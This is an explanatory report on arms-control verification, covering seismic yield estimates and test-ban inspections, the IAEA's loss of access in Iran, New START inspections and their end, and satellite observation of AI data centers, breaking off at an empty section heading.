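A legal Soviet test would appear to be almost three times the limit. American analysts corrected for this effect, but they disagreed for years about how large the correction should be. If it was too small, legal tests looked like violations. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely breaches. In their account of the negotiations, van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties and then called them a fatal flaw of seismic monitoring.

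The 1974 treaty's remedy was for each side to describe the geology of its test areas and disclose the yields of some tests, so that the other could calibrate its formula. But the two sides were to exchange this information when they ratified the treaty, and the United States would not ratify until it had better verification.

In 1988 the two governments tried a direct measurement, the Joint Verification Experiment. Each allowed the other's scientists to measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, in Nevada on August 17 and at Shagan River on September 14. The American method, called CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole close to the nuclear device. Instruments at the surface sent electrical pulses down the cable and timed their reflections from its lower end. The explosion's shock wave progressively crushed the cable, and the reflections came back sooner as the intact part got shorter. From the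 timing, the scientists could work out how fast the shock wave was moving through the rock, and from that the yield. Unlike a seismic estimate, the result did not depend on the thousands of kilometers of rock between Kazakhstan and a seismometer in Norway.

Seismic stations recorded the same explosions, so seismologists now had both a magnitude and a yield for a Soviet test, with the yield measured at the site by American instruments. One such pair fixes the constant *a* if the slope is known. The following year, Soviet scientists published data on 96 underground explosions at Semipalatinsk, the larger test site that includes Shagan River (cited in Ringdal 1989). More explosions help because they average out differences between individual shots, whereas a wrong constant distorts every estimate in the same direction.

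According to van der Vink and Paine, the negotiations changed American attitudes toward Soviet compliance. A new protocol in 1990 gave each side the right to measure the other's larger tests on site, and the treaty entered into force that December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test in October, so American scientists never measured a Soviet test under the protocol.

Calibration improved estimates of how large an explosion was, but it did nothing to show whether a small one was nuclear.

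### Non-interference clauses and encrypted missile data

The United States and the Soviet Union also promised not to obstruct the monitoring each did from outside the other's territory. In the ABM Treaty and the interim agreement on missile launchers, both of which came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1972, each side pledged "not to interfere with" the other's national technical means and not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". Covering a new missile silo, for example, would break the ban on concealment even if it didn't interfere with a satellite. Neither clause required a government to make its forces easier to see, and both agreements exempted existing construction practices.

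The concealment clause led to a long dispute over telemetry. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as acceleration and fuel use to its engineers, and foreign listeners can pick up the signal. American analysts used these intercepts to estimate the size of Soviet missiles and how many warheads they could carry. In the 1970s, Soviet engineers began to encrypt much of the data.

The second SALT treaty, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in 1979 and the United States never ratified, tried to settle the matter. It allowed encryption except where withholding the data "impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". The Americans complained that too much was encrypted. Soviet officials asked which measurements were missing, but the Americans would not answer, because a list would have shown what they could intercept. From 1984 the Reagan administration accused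 the Soviet Union of violating this rule. The two sides resolved the issue only in the 1991 START treaty, which banned most encryption of test telemetry and required each side to hand over its recordings.

The 1979 Iranian revolution also deprived the United States of its listening posts in northern Iran, which it had used to follow Soviet missile tests. The United States had needed Iran's permission to run these posts, though not the Soviet Union's.

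Soviet engineers could encrypt telemetry because they produced the signal and controlled the transmitter, but they could not encrypt a seismic wave.

### Inspections under the 1996 treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty combines national monitoring with inspections. Its verification article lets states use information from national technical means if they obtain it in line with international law, including respect for sovereignty. It forbids states to interfere with those means or with the international monitoring network, though they may protect sensitive sites unrelated to the treaty. A state can request an inspection based on its own data, the network's data or both.

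The request goes to an Executive Council of 51 member states, which has 96 hours to decide. At least 30 must vote in favor, so 22 members can block an inspection by voting against it or abstaining. The suspected state has no veto. If the Council approves, the team must arrive within six days of the request, far sooner than under the American plan of 1963. It can stay for 60 days, and a majority of the Council can extend the stay by up to 70 days or allow drilling. The host may restrict access to sensitive places but must then try to show by other means that it has complied. A government could still turn the inspectors away at the border, but it would be openly breaking the treaty.

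Inspectors would need to arrive quickly because the radioactive gases they look for decay. Besides xenon, they would look for argon-37, which forms when neutrons from the explosion strike calcium in the rock. It loses half its activity every 35 days, so a team that arrives within a week or two has a reasonable chance of finding it. Drilling into the cavity could recover fission products that last for decades.

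None of this is available yet. The treaty enters into force only after 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia had ratified but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until all nine ratify, there is no Executive Council to vote on a request, and the commission in Vienna can only prepare for the treaty's entry into force. CTBTO (2026) says that the treaty's means of dealing with explosions below 500 tonnes can be used only after entry into force. Until then, inspectors can come only if a government invites them.

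The Namibian Broadcasting Corporation reports that a large inspection exercise will run in Namibia from October 10 to November 20, 2026, the first on that scale since 2014.

An inspection would also need a fairly precise location. The treaty's protocol limits the search area to 1,000 square kilometers and 50 kilometers in any direction, so a single inspection could not cover both positions that the CTBTO published for the disputed events of June 2020.

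Other countries can detect a large test without the host's consent. At Shagan River, they needed that consent to find out how far off their yield estimates were. When a signal is too faint to identify, someone may have to inspect the site, which for now also requires the host's consent.

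## What did inspectors lose when Iran withdrew its cooperation?

Enriching uranium doesn't produce a shock wave that other countries can detect, and a few steel cylinders can hold months of output. Most of what outsiders know about the amount of enriched uranium in Iran therefore comes from inspectors Iran admitted or equipment they left behind. Iran restricted that access in stages from 2021, and wars in 2025 and 2026 interrupted what remained.

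### How the agency keeps count

Iran is a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliges it to put all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. Under its safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, Iran declares its nuclear facilities, supplies their designs, reports how much material each one holds and lets inspectors check this information. It has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location.

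Inspectors compare each building with its design, so that they know where uranium can enter or leave. They also weigh containers, take samples and measure enrichment, the share of uranium-235 in the material. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of this isotope, and weapons typically use about 90 percent. The accounts then have to balance:

$$D = (B + A - R) - E$$

Here *B* is the quantity at the last count, *A* the recorded additions since then, *R* the recorded removals and *E* the quantity inspectors find at the next count. If the difference *D* is larger than measurement error can explain, the host has to account for it.

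Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras to show that nobody has touched the material. The agency calls an unbroken record of this kind "continuity of knowledge." For highly enriched uranium, enriched to 20 percent or more, the agency aims to detect the diversion of one weapon's worth within a month.

Inspectors can fill some gaps in the record by weighing the uranium again, provided the host shows them all of it, but a new measurement may not explain a shortfall. If they returned to a bombed site and found 40 kilograms less than they expected, the missing uranium could be under rubble, or it could have leaked out as gas or been moved to a hidden store.

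Centrifuge production is harder to reconstruct, because inspectors could count every machine Iran showed them and still not know how many its workshops had made.

All this concerns places that the host has declared. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the IAEA introduced after it missed Iraq's secret program, requires broader declarations and lets inspectors visit other locations. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 and never ratified it, but applied it voluntarily until 2006 and again from January 2016. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) warns that without the protocol the agency cannot credibly rule out undeclared nuclear material and activities.

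### Cameras, centrifuges and inspectors, 2021 to 2023

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other countries gave the agency more access. The agency could watch the workshops that made rotor tubes and bellows, two main parts of a centrifuge. It could also follow Iran's production of heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and install devices inside the plants to measure enrichment.

The United States left the deal on May 8, 2018. Iran began to drop its own commitments exactly a year later and stopped carrying them out altogether on February 23, 2021. The agency lost access in this order:

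| What inspectors could check | Before February 2021 | Early June 2025 | Late February 2026 | Since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge production | Yes | No | No | No |
| Undeclared locations, under the Additional Protocol | Yes | No | No | No |
| Enrichment plants and their uranium | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Research reactors and other sites that the 2025 strikes missed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
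| Bushehr nuclear power plant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Centrifuge monitoring stopped in stages. Under a stopgap arrangement in 2021, the agency's cameras kept running, but Iran held the recordings and would hand them over only if it got relief from sanctions. While the cameras ran, the agency could still hope to fill the gap later by watching the recordings, but Iran never handed them over.

In June 2022 the agency's 35-member Board of Governors criticized Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran then removed the cameras and other equipment that the agency had installed under the 2015 deal, which ended the recording. In the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Director General Rafael Grossi reports that the agency lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate, and will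 not be able to restore it.

Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants, where they could count the centrifuges in use. Before the 2025 strikes there were more than 20,000, in 125 linked groups called cascades, which the gas passes through. The agency couldn't tell how many others Iran had built and stored, or whether any of them were running at a site it had never visited.

Iran also stopped giving early notice of new facilities. It had agreed in 2003 to submit design information as soon as it decided to build one, but from February 2021 it followed an older rule that allowed it to wait until about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The agency maintains that Iran cannot make this change on its own.

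In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, including enrichment specialists. A safeguards agreement lets a state object to individual inspectors, and Iran presented the step as a response to political pressure from the United States and three European governments. The agency lost people who knew the plants well enough to notice when something had changed. The loss is hard to measure because it removed no figures from the agency's reports. In September 2025 Iran still accepted 122 of the agency's inspectors.

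### The last count before the strikes

On June 12, 2025, the Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency arranged to visit the plant on June 13, but Israel attacked Iran that morning.

The agency halted its inspections for safety reasons, and Iran agreed. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran must declare any material it moved out of a safeguarded facility. The United States bombed three sites on June 22, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors. On July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation until the Supreme National Security Council decided certain conditions had been met.

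So Iran's decision did not start the gap in June 2025. The attacks did, and the law then kept inspectors from returning.

The agency's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium is for June 13, 2025, and it has repeated the same figures ever since:

| Material | Kilograms of uranium |
|---|---|
| Gas form, enriched up to 2% | 2,391.1 |
| Gas form, enriched up to 5% | 6,024.4 |
| Gas form, enriched up to 20% | 184.1 |
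| Gas form, enriched up to 60% | 440.9 |
| Other chemical forms | 834.4 |
| **Total** | **9,874.9** |

The "gas form" is uranium hexafluoride, a solid at room temperature that operators heat into a gas to feed the centrifuges. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. The agency calculated the other 8 from Iran's reports and the plants' past operation. The estimate is therefore firm for the day before the attacks, but it doesn't show how much survived them.

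The agency's yardstick for one weapon is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. By that measure the 60 percent stock held enough for

$$\frac{440.9 \times 0.60}{25} \approx 10.6$$

weapons, if Iran enriched it further. The stock had grown by 32.3 kilograms since May 17, a rate that would add another weapon's worth about every five weeks. A monthly check could have caught a diversion of that size fairly soon. By November 2026 inspectors had not seen the material for 17 months.

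### From the Cairo agreement to the Security Council

Grossi and Araghchi signed an arrangement in Cairo on September 9, 2025, to bring inspectors back. The November 2025 edition of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* sets out the terms. The agency would give advance notice of visits to undamaged facilities, as before. For the bombed facilities, Iran would send a report on the buildings and their uranium "at the earliest possible time", which the safeguards agreement already required it to do.

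A dispute over sanctions soon put the Cairo arrangement to restore monitoring at risk. France, Germany and the United Kingdom had asked in August for the return of the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted. According to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*, one of their concerns was that nobody was monitoring sites "of major proliferation concern". The sanctions returned on September 28, and Iran moved to suspend the arrangement, as the association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports.

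Iran still let inspectors into some sites. By mid-November they had visited seven of the 13 undamaged facilities and none of the bombed ones. On November 20 the Board asked for details of the uranium stock, and Iran declared the Cairo arrangement terminated the same day. It kept admitting inspectors to undamaged sites, and by late February 2026 they had visited all of them except a power plant in the early stages of construction, which held no nuclear material.

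Those visits did let the agency confirm that, as of late December 2025, nobody at the Tehran Research Reactor or a nearby isotope plant was reprocessing spent fuel, which separates out the plutonium.

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its work there. It returned to Bushehr on June 1, but nowhere else. Grossi reported in the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that he could no longer rule out reprocessing at the two Tehran sites. Iran had given him no information about any facility except Bushehr, a power station that doesn't enrich uranium.

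Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear* (2026) covers a Board resolution of June 10 that demanded access but did not refer Iran to the UN Security Council. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of the agency's November report, describes a memorandum that Donald Trump and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed on June 17. Under a final agreement, Iran would have settled what would happen to its enriched uranium, and one method was to dilute it inside the country under agency supervision. On July 8, Trump declared the memorandum over.

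On September 9 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Inspectors visited Bushehr in September and October but could not enter any of the other facilities they had asked to see. In his report of November 13, Grossi said that the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use. This finding reflects missing evidence and, as Tabnak points out, does not prove diversion.

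### What satellites and intelligence could replace

The agency turned to commercial satellite images, which showed the damage from the 2025 strikes fairly well. At Natanz, the strikes destroyed the pilot enrichment plant's above-ground building and appeared to have hit the underground halls there directly. At Karaj, they destroyed two buildings of a centrifuge workshop. Fordow lies deep inside a mountain, so the agency could say only that it expected "very significant damage" there.

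Later images showed people at work again. In February 2026 the agency reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan and activity at Natanz and Fordow. Without access, it could not confirm the purpose of any of it. Trucks at a tunnel entrance may be carrying uranium out, bringing in earth to block the tunnel, or supplying a repair crew.

Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* adds that this was the agency's first confirmation that Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent in the tunnels, which appear to have escaped destruction in June 2025. The agency and Western governments believe that most of the 60 percent stock survived. They may well be right, but a belief that "the bulk" is intact can't replace a count, because a tenth of the stock would be enough for one weapon by the agency's measure.

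The material also takes up little space. As a solid, all the uranium hexafluoride enriched to 60 percent would fill about 130 liters, roughly a bathtub, not counting the cylinders. A satellite can photograph a truck carrying the cylinders but cannot identify the load.

The new plant at Isfahan is even harder to assess. The agency has never visited it and does not know exactly where it is, whether it holds uranium or whether it ever operated. Iran said in February 2026 that the plant had been "subjected to" military attacks, but analysts can't check this claim against an image without knowing which building or tunnel to look at.

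Secret intelligence may be better than the public record. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* links to an earlier report in which Grossi said that Iran was not actively enriching. In his formal reports he is more cautious, writing that the agency cannot verify whether Iran has suspended enrichment. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in the autumn of 2026 the US State Department was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. The offer suggests that US intelligence has gaps, although it might also be meant to unsettle Iranian officials.

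### Iran's reasons and the replies

Iran linked its earlier restrictions to sanctions. It argued that the United States had broken the 2015 deal first, and that Iran owed no extra transparency once it stopped receiving the deal's benefits. This argument is stronger for the cameras and the Additional Protocol than for the basic safeguards agreement, which predates the deal by four decades.

Since June 2025 Iran has mainly cited the attacks to justify withholding cooperation. Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, blamed the United States and Israel for the situation. In February 2026 Iran wrote to the agency that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi has said repeatedly that no state should ever attack a nuclear facility, but he replied that Iran could not make its cooperation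 conditional on the removal of perceived threats.

Iran also fears that inspections help its enemies choose targets. One dispute concerned an inspection at Fordow on May 14, 2025. In the September edition of *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA admits that two inspectors took pages describing part of the plant's interior to Vienna instead of leaving them at the site. The agency expressed regret and returned the pages on May 26. In August, after American bombs had struck Fordow, Iran barred both inspectors. The agency called the ban unjustified, saying that the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security and that nobody had breached confidentiality.

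The timing of the attacks has added to the suspicion. Israel struck the day after the Board's resolution of June 12, 2025, and the second war began a day after the date on the agency's report about the Isfahan tunnels. The dates are poor evidence that either document prompted an attack, because governments don't prepare such campaigns overnight. Still, Iran accuses the attackers of using the inspectors' authority as legal cover. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from the Iranian outlet ABNA24, makes the broader complaint that the United States has access to inspectors' information and nobody can guarantee it won't use this to plan strikes. The article doesn't document a leak, but the risk is real to some extent because the agency reports its findings to member states, including the United States.

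Iran also objected to the American reward, calling it "appalling" and suggesting that it could tempt inspectors to spy for the United States. Grossi replied in a letter of November 12, 2026, that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

The UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, defends the agency's work as "professional, independent, and impartial". At the Board's November meeting, the same four governments cited Grossi in saying that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from entering the damaged sites. They may be right, but Iran's objection is that inspections might be followed by airstrikes.

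Russia, which had itself stopped inspections under New START, also spoke for Iran and China at that meeting. Vesti Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran* reports their terms for a full resumption of inspections: an end to hostilities, an end to threats of renewed attack, and convincing guarantees that neither will recur. The agency can offer stricter handling of documents and different procedures for visits, but not those guarantees, because it doesn't control what the United States and Israel do.

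## What could still be verified after New START inspections stopped?

The weapons that New START limited are much easier to see from space than a cylinder of enriched uranium. A missile silo is a fixed shaft with a heavy lid, and Russia's newest missile submarines are about 170 meters long. After Russia stopped admitting American inspectors and sending data, the United States could still count most of these weapons, but it lost its best evidence of how many warheads they carried.

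### Limits and layers

New START entered into force in February 2011 and gave the United States and Russia seven years to meet three limits. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the first figures Russia declared under the treaty. Russia's last declaration covered its forces as of September 2022.

| What the treaty counted | Limit | Russia, February 2011 | Russia, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
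| Deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers | 700 | 521 | 540 |
| Warheads deployed on them | 1,550 | 1,537 | 1,549 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 865 | 759 |

New START counted the actual number of warheads on each missile (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2020). It counted each bomber as one warhead, however many weapons the bomber could carry.

Each side watched the other with satellites and other national technical means, and the treaty barred interference with them. Twice a year, each side also declared its totals and the number of missile warheads at every missile and submarine base. If a missile went from a silo to a storage depot, its owner had to notify the other side. The two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications in the first 12 years. They could also share flight-test data from up to five launches a year, and they took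 disputes to a joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission.

Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* counts among the treaty's main improvements. If inspectors at one base read an identifier that Russia had listed at another, Russia had either made a mistake or lied.

The declarations also helped analysts interpret satellite images. Analysts might see a submarine in a repair yard and learn from a notification that its missiles were no longer aboard, so their warheads no longer counted as deployed. According to a Senate report quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the United States was expected to learn each missile's "deployment and maintenance routine" over time.

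Up to ten of the 18 inspections a year were Type One inspections, which went to bases with deployed weapons. The rest went to places that held only non-deployed weapons, such as storage depots.

### Counting the warheads on one missile

On August 23, 2011, ten Russian inspectors visited Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, where the United States keeps Minuteman III missiles in silos. The base had 24 hours' notice, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START Comes to Minot*. American teams followed the same rules in Russia.

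The inspectors flew to an agreed airport and had up to four hours after landing to name the base they wanted to see. Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the host then had 24 hours to take them there. In the meantime, the host had to stop moving weapons at the base that the inspectors might want to check.

When the team arrived, the base's officers declared how many reentry vehicles each deployed missile carried. A reentry vehicle is the cone that protects a warhead as it falls through the atmosphere, and the treaty counted each one as a warhead. The inspectors chose one missile and read its identifier. The host's crew then showed them the missile's front section, where the reentry vehicles sit. The crew could cover these to hide their design, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes, so the inspectors counted covered shapes.

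A missile can also carry objects that are not warheads, such as decoys. If the host said that an object was non-nuclear, the inspectors could ask for a neutron measurement, because warheads give off neutrons. The host's escort operated the detector, but the inspectors first confirmed that it worked, and they chose the point on the object to measure. The escort took the average background count, *B*, at least 50 meters away. The annex then set a threshold:

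$$T = B + 4\sqrt{B}$$

With a background of 100 counts, the threshold was 140. Random counts typically differ from their average by about the square root of that average, which here is 10, so an object that gave off no neutrons would very rarely read above 140. Both sides accepted an object as non-nuclear if its reading was at or below the threshold.

One missile per visit is a small sample. Suppose Russia had secretly added a warhead to one in 20 of its deployed missiles, or roughly 25 missiles in all. If American inspectors picked ten missiles at random in a year, the chance of choosing at least one of the altered missiles would be

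$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Russia could probably avoid discovery for one year if it cheated, but over three years the chance of discovery would rise to 79 percent. Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary at the negotiations, told the Senate that the inspections would deter cheating as well as detect it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*. The deterrent was stronger than under the 1991 START treaty, whose inspectors checked only that a missile carried no more warheads than the maximum for its type. Under New START, Russia had to declare the exact number of warheads on each missile at the base before it knew which missile the inspectors would choose.

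### From a pandemic pause to expiry

The two governments agreed in March 2020 to pause inspections because of COVID-19, but declarations and notifications continued. On August 8, 2022, during talks on restarting inspections, Russia announced that it was temporarily exempting its facilities from them. In November it called off the commission's Cairo meeting at short notice. In January 2023 the State Department found for the first time that Russia was violating the treaty.

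President Putin announced on February 21, 2023, that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. Russia stopped sending notifications a week later and never sent the data update due that March, but it promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

The United States called the suspension "legally invalid" and responded with what it described as lawful countermeasures. It withheld its own data update from Russia, though it published its totals. From June 1 it also withheld notifications about its missiles and launchers. Russia thus had less information about American forces but still did not return to the treaty. Both countries continued to notify each other of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

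New START was due to expire on February 5, 2026. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. The offer did not include verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded "like a good idea", but he never accepted it. On the day the treaty expired, he called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Calls for Arms Treaty With Russia as New START Expires* (2026). PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* reports that Russia then promised to respect the limits for as long as the United States did.

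Nothing has replaced the treaty. American and Russian officials met in Geneva on February 23 to discuss a multilateral agreement, according to Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026). On November 19 Trump, Putin and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable for it. In December the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) found that negotiations had still not begun.

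New START's non-interference pledge expired along with the limits, so the treaty no longer forbids Russia to hide its missiles from American satellites.

### Russia's reasons and the American reply

After Russia invaded Ukraine, Western countries closed their airspace to Russian aircraft and tightened their visa rules. In August 2022 the Russian Foreign Ministry argued that these restrictions kept Russian inspectors from reaching American bases, while American inspectors could still reach Russian ones. The State Department replied that the sanctions did not prevent Russian inspectors from coming. No Russian inspection took place to test that claim.

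In December 2022 Ukrainian drones struck Engels, a nuclear bomber base on the Volga. In his February speech, Putin said that NATO specialists had helped to equip the drones, and asked why Russia should let the same countries inspect its defense facilities. He also said that Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, his conditions for a return to the treaty were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and bring France and the United Kingdom into arms control.

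US Secretary of State Antony Blinken had said after the first strikes that the United States had neither encouraged nor enabled Ukraine to attack targets inside Russia. The State Department maintained that Russia remained bound by the treaty regardless of its complaints about the war.

Russia, like Iran, fears that inspectors might help an enemy choose targets, but Russia's fear seems less well founded. The treaty already obliged each side to give the other diagrams of its bases with geographic coordinates, and satellites can photograph bombers parked in the open. Ukraine could find the Engels air base without an American inspector's help. But Russia also did not want to open its nuclear bases to a country that was arming its enemy, and that political objection doesn't depend on inspectors leaking anything.

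### What the United States could still assess

In its annual *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), which covers 2024, the State Department could not certify that Russia was complying and gave no totals for Russian forces. It still had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits.

The department was less sure about small violations. It judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it "by a small number" at times. The Federation of American Scientists presents this as a change from the department's earlier findings.

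In its unclassified report, the department raised no similar concern about the limits on missiles, bombers and launchers, partly because analysts can count silos, submarines and bombers in satellite images. When Ukrainian drones destroyed bombers at several Russian air bases in June 2025, commercial satellite photographs showed the wrecks within days. Mobile missiles are harder to count because they spend much of their time in garages.

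Russia was also much closer to some limits than others. According to its last declaration, it would have needed 161 more deployed missiles and bombers to exceed the limit of 700, but only two more warheads to exceed the limit of 1,550.

A satellite can't see those two warheads, because a silo lid or a missile's nose covers them. The same type of missile can also carry different numbers. The treaty's own figures give an idea of how far an estimate from launchers alone could go wrong. Between September 2013 and September 2016, Russia's deployed missiles and bombers increased from 473 to 508, while its deployed warheads increased from 1,400 to 1,796. (This was legal, since the limits did not apply until 2018.) An analyst who assumed that the average load had stayed the same would have expected

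$$508 \times \frac{1{,}400}{473} \approx 1{,}504$$

warheads and missed almost 300. A good analyst would have done better by noticing that Russia was introducing missiles that carry more warheads, but would still have had to guess how many each one carried.

Unofficial estimates have the same difficulty. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* cites a 2025 Federation of American Scientists estimate of about 1,718 deployed Russian warheads. The federation includes weapons stored at bomber bases, while the treaty counted one warhead per bomber, so the estimate is not evidence of a violation.

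The State Department said the most important losses were the twice-yearly declarations, the notifications and the inspections. The declarations had given it a Russian figure to compare with its own estimate, the notifications had let it follow small changes as missiles went in and out of service, and the inspections had let it look at the front of a missile. It conceded that restoring all three would still have left some doubt about the exact number of warheads.

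The department also concluded that Russia's violations did not threaten American national security. A few extra warheads would not have been militarily significant by the older American standard for a verifiable treaty.

The worry for the future is a larger increase, since both countries keep warheads in reserve and many of their missiles have room for more. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, warned Congress that Russia could add warheads faster than the United States if both abandoned the limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. American intelligence would probably notice a large Russian increase, because it would involve convoys and cranes at many bases, but might not be able to tell how many warheads Russia had added. NTI, an American nuclear security organization, warns that losing the data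 and the commission encourages each side to plan for the worst case.

### The Russian and Iranian withdrawals compared

In both Russia and Iran, remote observation could still show large objects but not what was inside them. Satellites could photograph a Russian silo but not its warheads, and trucks at the Isfahan tunnels but not their loads. The State Department and the IAEA each insisted that the host was still legally bound to cooperate, but inspectors still could not enter a Russian missile base or Iran's bombed enrichment plants.

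The United States lost its knowledge of Russian forces more gradually. American inspectors had visited Soviet and Russian missile bases on and off since 1988. When Russia stopped sending data in February 2023, its last declaration was less than six months old and described a force whose submarines and silos take years to build. But the information still goes out of date, and by the time the treaty expired, no American inspector had counted the warheads on a Russian missile for almost six years.

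Warheads also count as deployed only when they are mounted on something large, such as a missile. If analysts know how many missiles Russia has and how many warheads each type can carry, they can calculate a maximum, though the true number may be well below it. They can't use satellite images to set a maximum for the uranium in a tunnel, and Iran could move the material by truck. They have only the inspectors' count from June 2025, which doesn't include anything Iran may have enriched since.

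The same uncertainty matters more in Iran than in Russia. Twenty undeclared warheads would add little more than 1 percent to Russia's deployed force. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and a tenth of its uranium enriched to 60 percent could be enough for its first.

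## What can be seen of AI computing from outside a country?

A large data center is easier to find than a cylinder of uranium because it stays in one place, usually takes more than a year to build and gives off heat for as long as it runs. It is about as hard to see into as a missile silo.

### Electricity in, heat out

Practically all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, which the operator has to remove before the chip overheats. A data center that draws 10 megawatts therefore gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. In just under five days, that adds up to the energy of a one-kiloton nuclear explosion, but the heat leaves as warm air or water vapor, which seismometers abroad do not detect.

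The heat that chips give off depends on how hard they work, so chips used for a forbidden training run give off as much heat as equally busy chips used to answer customers' questions.

The equipment that handles all this power is too big to fit easily indoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the nonprofit research institute catalogs large AI data centers, lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories. Cooling units stand around the building or on its roof, and from above they look like boxes with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, form rows of plain boxes along the walls. A nearby substation has transformers that lower the voltage of grid power. In China, substations are often housed in their own buildings, so an analyst used to American examples might overlook one.

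### Optical, thermal and radar satellites

Optical satellites photograph the ground in reflected sunlight. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images in which each pixel covers 10 meters, enough to show cleared land and new buildings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) finds that recognizing a substation or a cooling tower requires pixels of 50 centimeters or less. Counting the small fans on some cooling units requires pixels smaller than 30 centimeters. Clouds block the view, and a roof hides everything under it, though an image taken during construction may show the floor layout for racks of chips. Scher and Thiergart doubt that optical images can distinguish an AI data center from one used for other computing.

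Thermal sensors record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, so they may show whether a finished building is running. The British company SatVu launched a satellite on March 30, 2026, whose thermal images have pixels of up to 3.5 meters, each covering about 50 times the area of a 50-centimeter pixel. At that resolution, a row of working cooling units might stand out, but an individual fan would not. SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of the same resolution from Rockdale, Texas, which it said showed cooling systems and substations in operation. The company sells such images, so its claim needs independent confirmation. The site is a bitcoin mine, whose machines also make a building hot, so heat alone does not show that a building is used for AI computing.

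Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings whose temperature hardly changes over the day, since AI chips tend to run around the clock. This would require several satellite passes a day, and it could also pick out bitcoin mines, many of which run around the clock too.

Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, which lets them work at night and through cloud. They show metal structures well, and comparing images from successive passes can show where somebody has dug or built. They don't measure heat. The Federation of American Scientists leaves both thermal and radar images to future research, so there is little public evidence of how much either adds to the monitoring of data centers.

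### Aircraft, electricity records and sensors on the ground

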